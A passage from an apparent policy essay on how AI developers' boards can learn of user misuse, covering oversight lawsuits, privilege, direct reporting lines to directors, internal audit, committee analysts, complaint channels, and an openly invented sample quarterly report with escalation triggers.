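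The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so enforcing its commitments, including the mission-only rule for safety issues, is up to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation also owns stock in the business and could in principle sue that company's directors, but most of the people who would decide whether to sue are themselves directors of the company.

In an oversight suit, OpenAI would seek compensation from its directors, so the lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge and over its charitable mission are not oversight suits.

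### Written warnings and silence

In September 2025 the Court of Chancery largely refused to dismiss a suit against directors of Regions, an American bank. A former in-house lawyer had warned the board by sending it a draft complaint about the bank's unlawful overdraft practices, according to Sidley's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* (2025).

*Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Regions reached a confidential settlement with the lawyer within two weeks. The CFPB demanded information about the practices in September 2020, but the bank did not end them until July 2021. It later paid $141 million to cover the overcharges, plus a $50 million penalty. The stockholder wants the directors to repay all $191 million personally. The bank had hired outside lawyers to investigate, but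 the court held that this did not automatically rule out bad faith when the practices continued.

Regions' directors would have been harder to sue if the complaint had reached only a middle manager, as the password warning at SolarWinds reached only the IT staff. Unfortunately, this could give a lawyer at an AI developer another reason to keep doubts and admissions out of board papers. Leaving them out makes it harder to prove later what directors knew, and also makes directors less likely to know about problems.

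A court can treat a gap in a board's records as evidence. Since a 2025 amendment to Delaware law, the records that stockholders can inspect before they sue are mainly formal ones, such as minutes and board papers. In the Boeing case, as Weil (2021) reported, the court considered it reasonable to infer that information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the company's documents. If misuse does not appear in two years of minutes, a judge may conclude that the directors never discussed it, even if they often did so informally.

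The suit against TransUnion's directors ended early because board papers showed that they had received updates for years. The law firm MoFo therefore advises that minutes should summarize how directors discussed a problem, asked questions and directed action. MoFo also presents the TransUnion decision as a warning to boards that fail to follow up, but doesn't mention that the directors won.

This reply is only partly convincing. The silence in Boeing's records was dangerous for its directors because stockholders could describe a board with no safety routine. SolarWinds had little on paper beyond two committees and one briefing, and its directors won. A cautious lawyer could therefore aim for a thin record, with a committee that meets and receives general presentations but seldom sees a specific finding. Such a committee would oversee misuse poorly but protect directors fairly well from liability,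 unless someone could prove that they had chosen this arrangement to avoid learning about misuse.

Companies can also send bad news through their lawyers to keep it out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's opinion on whether a filter failure violated SB 53 would probably be privileged, but the dates when the filter was off would not. The privilege also has exceptions. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court required Walmart to give a stockholder privileged documents about its investigation of alleged bribery in Mexico. Directors who cite their lawyers' advice as a defense, as TransUnion's did, generally have to disclose that advice.

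Privilege has drawbacks for directors too. If every misuse report has to go through the legal department to qualify for privilege, directors will get it later, and lawyers will have more chances to remove the parts directors need. A company could avoid much of this by having investigators write a factual report for the board and lawyers write a separate opinion on it.

Anthropic's rule on sharing internal criticism of Risk Reports and the quarterly reports on employee disclosures under SB 53 limit lawyers' ability to keep warnings out of written records. An employee's disclosure could resemble the complaint that the Regions board received, and a stockholder could later ask what the directors did about it. The directors' best protection would be to ask management to fix the problem by a set date and to check at the next meeting whether the fix had worked.

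## Reporting to directors without going through management

A direct reporting line gives a specialist the right and the duty to report to directors without management approving the content. At an AI developer, the specialist could be the head of threat intelligence, an auditor or an analyst who works for a board committee. The line would bypass managers who remove doubts and embarrassing facts when they shorten a misuse finding. Regulators have required banks, listed companies and Facebook to set up such lines. It is not public whether any frontier developer has given one to its misuse investigators.

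### Private sessions with investigators

The easiest arrangement is a half-hour meeting each quarter in which the head of threat intelligence talks to the safety committee without the executives in the room. The directors can ask which case worried the team most and what management took out of the board paper.

Listed American companies have long had ways for accounting concerns to reach directors without going through management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. Every committee member must be independent of management. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and it must have a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. The New York Stock Exchange also requires audit committees to meet separately with the auditors and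 with management.

Congress passed the act after a series of frauds, including one at the telephone company WorldCom. In 2002 WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone her review, but she went to the chair of the audit committee. Within weeks WorldCom fired the chief financial officer and admitted that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion. If Cooper had needed his approval to approach the committee, it would probably have learned of the problem much later.

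Not every investigator would do what Cooper did, since the chief executive usually controls an investigator's pay and can fire her. If a director asks him an awkward question a week after a private session, he can guess who prompted it. If sessions are held every quarter, with or without bad news, at least nobody has to ask for one. The head of threat intelligence may also want to leave out a case that her team missed for three months, so directors should sometimes talk to the investigators who work for her.

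Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave some specialists better protection. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about their control over their data. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy committee of independent directors that meets at least four times a year. An outside assessor examines the company's privacy program and meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook can remove the assessor or its privacy compliance officers only if a majority of the committee agrees.

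The assessor also gets a list of all the quarter's privacy decisions at least 21 days before the committee meets, so it can notice what management's briefing leaves out. A list of every serious misuse case would allow the same check on briefings to a safety committee. The order does less to ensure that the committee gets urgent news. If Facebook confirms that an outsider has improperly obtained the data of 500 or more users, it must inform the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, but that deadline does not apply to telling the committee.

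Two FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. According to the law firm Hunton, they thought it did not go far enough and objected that it held no individual liable. The settlement did require Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance every quarter. The FTC later sought to change the order, which Meta opposed. But the FTC can enforce the committee's rights for 20 years, whereas an AI developer's board could withdraw a voluntary version at its next meeting.

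### A chief risk officer with two bosses

Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), US bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets must appoint a chief risk officer to oversee risk across the whole company. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which receives a report at least every quarter. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, so a large bonus for increasing lending would be hard to defend.

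The rule also sets requirements for the committee that receives the reports. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the previous three years, and at least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must keep full records of its meetings. Federal regulations (published online in the eCFR) set the same double reporting line for certain savings and loan holding companies.

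An AI developer's chief risk officer could cover fraud, hacking and weapons work in the same report, including cases too small to fall under a safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a narrower job and helps approve releases, so directors who relied on this officer would hear about release decisions from someone who helped make them. Anthropic's policy does not give the board control over the officer's pay or dismissal.

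If a reporting line to directors starts near the top of a company, they also miss problems that staff lower down don't pass up. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades in 2012. The investment office responsible also had its own risk officer, but the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the Senate that this office had misinformed senior management. An AI developer could have the same problem if product managers played down misuse before the chief risk officer heard of it.

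US regulators may soon ask less of medium-sized banks. In December 2025 the OCC, another bank regulator, proposed raising the threshold for its risk governance guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion (OCC, 2025).

### What studies of the 2008 crisis found

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared the stock returns and return on equity of US banks during the crisis, controlling for factors such as board size and independence. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no clear relationship with performance or a negative one.

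Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, the chief risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. Banks with higher scores also had lower risk from 1995 to 2010 as a whole.

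Neither study proves that the reporting arrangements protected the banks, because cautious banks may both choose such arrangements and make safer loans. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 20% of their value in a crisis and 50 aggressive banks each lose 60%. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have a direct line to the board, banks with the line lose 28% on average and banks without it lose 52%, even though the line has no effect.

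Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by following the same banks over time, which removes the influence of a bank's permanent traits. Their results could still reflect the influence of a new chief executive who hires a strong risk officer and sells the riskiest loans in the same year. Their score also combines several features, so it does not isolate the effect of reporting to the board.

The results might not carry over to AI misuse even if they were causal. A bank's stockholders lose money when its loans go bad, so a board that hears about bad loans has a strong reason to act, whereas most of the harm from a romance scam falls on people outside the AI company. The company's directors could receive an excellent report and still decide that stricter safeguards cost too much.

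### Auditors who check the safeguards

Internal audit is a team of employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board, usually to its audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI developers set one up. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. For instance, if the risk officer reports that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, the auditor might add that the testers used only English requests.

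Auditors need to stay out of the daily operations they assess. Threat intelligence staff ban users and help improve safeguards, so they would be poor judges of whether their own work is good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework in substance or only formally.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors could examine tests of the models, the systems around the models, or the way the company makes decisions. For misuse, the systems are probably the best place to start. Auditors would check whether logs capture the relevant conversations and whether staff act on alerts and can contain an incident in time. Checking only the decision-making can give false comfort. For example, the credit reporting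 company Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed a known vulnerability.

Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biology filters for about 11 months. An audit might have found this by sending each platform a request that the filters should block. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. A yearly check at a random time would have had about a 92% chance (11/12) of falling within those 11 months, and a check every three years about a 31% chance (11/36). Anthropic might well have considered the platforms low-risk, because the public could not use them.

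Gomez and colleagues also describe unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks, which would suit a sudden problem better than the next annual audit. They favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can see secret material, while outsiders have skills the company may lack and look more independent. The company could let only the head of audit see the most sensitive files.

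Europe's code of practice for AI developers is already a step towards this kind of reporting. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking how well they manage systemic risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the checking.

Schuett acknowledges that executives find informal ways to influence internal auditors, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that audits can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. He also found it hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything in the dispute between OpenAI's board and Sam Altman.

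When he wrote, Schuett saw no sign that frontier developers had an internal audit team. Alphabet has one for the whole company, but it has not made public how much time its auditors spend on misuse of Gemini.

### Analysts who work for the committee

A committee could also hire two or three analysts of its own, let them read the threat intelligence team's case files, and have them report to its chair. They would read current cases, whereas an auditor might look at the misuse team once a year.

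The analysts would have to choose carefully which cases to read. Suppose investigators close 2,000 cases in a quarter, and directors should have heard about 20 that never reached them. If the analysts read 50 cases at random, they will find an average of 0.5 of those 20. If 15 of the 20 are among the 100 cases that narrowly missed the threshold for telling senior managers, reading 50 of those 100 will uncover seven or eight on average. Both results depend on invented figures, but reading near misses is probably a better use of an analyst's time than reading cases at random.

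This design would address one of the main complaints about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that it has no publicly known staff of its own. Not For Private Gain also noted in September 2026 that the nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive, which the campaign thinks probably weakens the nonprofit's oversight. The campaign wants OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Without them, an analyst who wanted to read a private conversation might have to ask the company's lawyers for permission.

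Analysts can lose their independence without anyone putting pressure on them. After two years of regular contact with the investigators, they may share the investigators' view of which cases are uninteresting. Fixed terms would help, though new analysts would need time to learn the systems. The committee should also control the analysts' budget and access to the files, because a manager who can cut off that access can end an awkward inquiry.

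### Why a complaint is not a misuse finding

AI developers have described staff complaint channels in more detail than any other direct route to directors. Under Anthropic's safety framework, staff can report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work for that officer. The company must investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who complained from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

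An earlier policy on these reports covered only breaches of the framework. AIWI, which analyzed the policy, noted that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models could apparently use the channel too.

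Executives still handle most complaints first. The framework does not require the director who receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to be independent of management. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both executives and directors, so a complaint sent to either would technically meet the requirement. The framework has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive. The quarterly updates to the board are a useful check on how complaints are handled.

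These channels carry allegations that the company broke a rule, whereas a misuse finding is a conclusion about what a user did. For example, an investigator alarmed by the return of the chikungunya platform's operator would have had no obvious breach to report. An employee who noticed the missing filters on the contractors' platforms could have reported a breach without knowing of any misuse.

An investigator whose only route to directors is a complaint channel has to accuse colleagues in order to report a worrying finding. Many would probably decide it wasn't worth the trouble. A quarterly misuse report to directors avoids this, because it makes reporting such findings a routine part of the investigator's job.

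### Objections to direct lines

Banks have had double reporting lines for years, but the simplest arrangement is for the investigator to report findings to both the committee and the chief executive, and take daily assignments only from the chief executive. Executives may otherwise object that nobody can work for two bosses. If the committee wanted an investigation of returning fraudsters and the chief executive wanted the same staff to prepare for a launch, the team wouldn't know whom to obey. If the committee wants more done, it can use its own analysts or take the matter to the full board. The chief executive should normally get the report at the same time as the directors, so that he can respond to it.

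Directors who see case files may also start making management's decisions. One might call an investigator to ask why a particular account is still open, and calls like that could soon set the team's priorities. A written rule could allow directors to question a policy or a pattern of cases but not to order a ban. This rule will not always hold in an emergency, and directors who learn of a serious problem also have a legal reason to get involved. Still, it seems less dangerous for a committee to ask too much about fraud than never to hear of it.

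The effect on colleagues is harder to deal with. Engineers who expect their mistakes to appear in a report to the board may stop telling investigators about weak safeguards. Schuett expects some staff to oppose auditors for this reason, especially if they could be personally liable. Investigators can leave the names of junior staff out of a report and give the engineers two days to correct factual errors. Neither measure would reassure a manager whose whole department has done badly. Directors might then get more candid reports based on less information, which is a reason to compare the reports with other evidence, such as an audit.

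Users have a claim to privacy too. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit auditors' access that would also work for a committee's analysts. A company can give different people access to different levels of detail, let them read files only in a secure environment, and end their access after a set time. These limits also help keep instructions for making a weapon from spreading further inside the company.

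If a company adopted every design, its directors would hear about misuse from an investigator, a risk officer, an auditor and their own analysts. Schuett warns that boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when such work is uncoordinated. A small developer could start with private sessions and a short quarterly report, add one analyst, and have an auditor check the figures once a year.

### A one-page quarterly report

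The number of banned accounts is a poor opening for a report to directors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, or roughly 8,000 a day. The company bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so directors can learn little about serious harm from the total.

The company, cases and figures in the report below are invented. The report begins with cases that investigators have confirmed. The head of threat intelligence signs it, and management can add a comment but can't change the text.

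| Invented figures | January–March 2027 | October–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse cases confirmed | 240 | 210 |
| Fraud | 150 | 130 |
| Hacking | 60 | 52 |
| Influence operations | 20 | 19 |
| Violence | 7 | 6 |
| Weapons | 3 | 3 |
| Test accounts caught, out of 200 | 90 | 80 |
| Banned operators known to have returned within 30 days | 60 (25%) | 42 (20%) |
| Safeguards found switched off | 1 | 0 |
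| Cases where staff disagreed about telling the police | 2 | 1 |

> Our main concern is that more banned operators are coming back. One fraud group returned four times in 30 days with new payment cards, and we are about 70% confident that identity checks would have stopped at least three of those returns. The biology filter was off in one older product from February 3 to 9. We reread all the biology conversations from those days and found no misuse. The committee's chair heard about the failure on February 10. We told the police about one user who threatened a relative. We did not report another, who described attacking a former workplace but gave no date, though two of the five investigators on that case wanted to. The chair heard about that disagreement the next day. Our test accounts imitate fraud and hacking, so we learn little from them about how much weapons work we miss. We need a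 decision on whether to require identity checks for new accounts before the May release, which would cost about $3 million a quarter. Management says the checks would turn away honest customers and proposes a trial in two countries first.

The number of cases rose by 14%, but the share of test accounts caught also rose, from 40% to 45%. If those shares held for real misuse, the total would have barely changed, from about 525 cases in the earlier quarter to 533 in the later one. The rise in returning operators could also be chance, since it is only five percentage points on a few hundred cases. A director might support the trial and ask for the next quarter's figure before paying for checks everywhere. She would also know that the chief executive and the investigators see the problem differently, which she might never have learned from a report that management wrote alone.

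### Three escalation triggers

Some findings shouldn't wait for the quarterly page. Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that a board committee should hear promptly when management bypasses a safeguard, and that companies should record, before releasing a model, who overrode a safety decision and why. The triggers below apply a similar idea to misuse. Their deadlines and expected numbers are invented.

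| What happened | Deadline for telling the committee's chair | Expected alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that directors believe is on has been off for more than 24 hours | 24 hours after discovery | 2 |
| An operator banned over weapons or dangerous biology has returned | 72 hours after discovery | 4 |
| At least two people on a case want to tell the police, and the company decides not to | 24 hours after the decision | 6 |

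The head of threat intelligence sends the alert and copies the chief executive. If the head of threat intelligence misses the deadline, any investigator on the case may send it, so that no one person can block it. The chair decides whether the other members need to hear about it before their next meeting. With about one alert a month, the chair should have time to read each one carefully.

The triggers need careful wording. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's leaders or its employees decided not to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. A trigger that applied only when an executive overruled the staff might have missed the case, so the trigger in the table applies no matter who makes the decision. Anthropic never claimed that the scientists behind the chikungunya application wanted a weapon. A trigger limited to weapons work could have missed their platform's return, but one that includes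 dangerous biology would have brought it to the chair within three days of its discovery.
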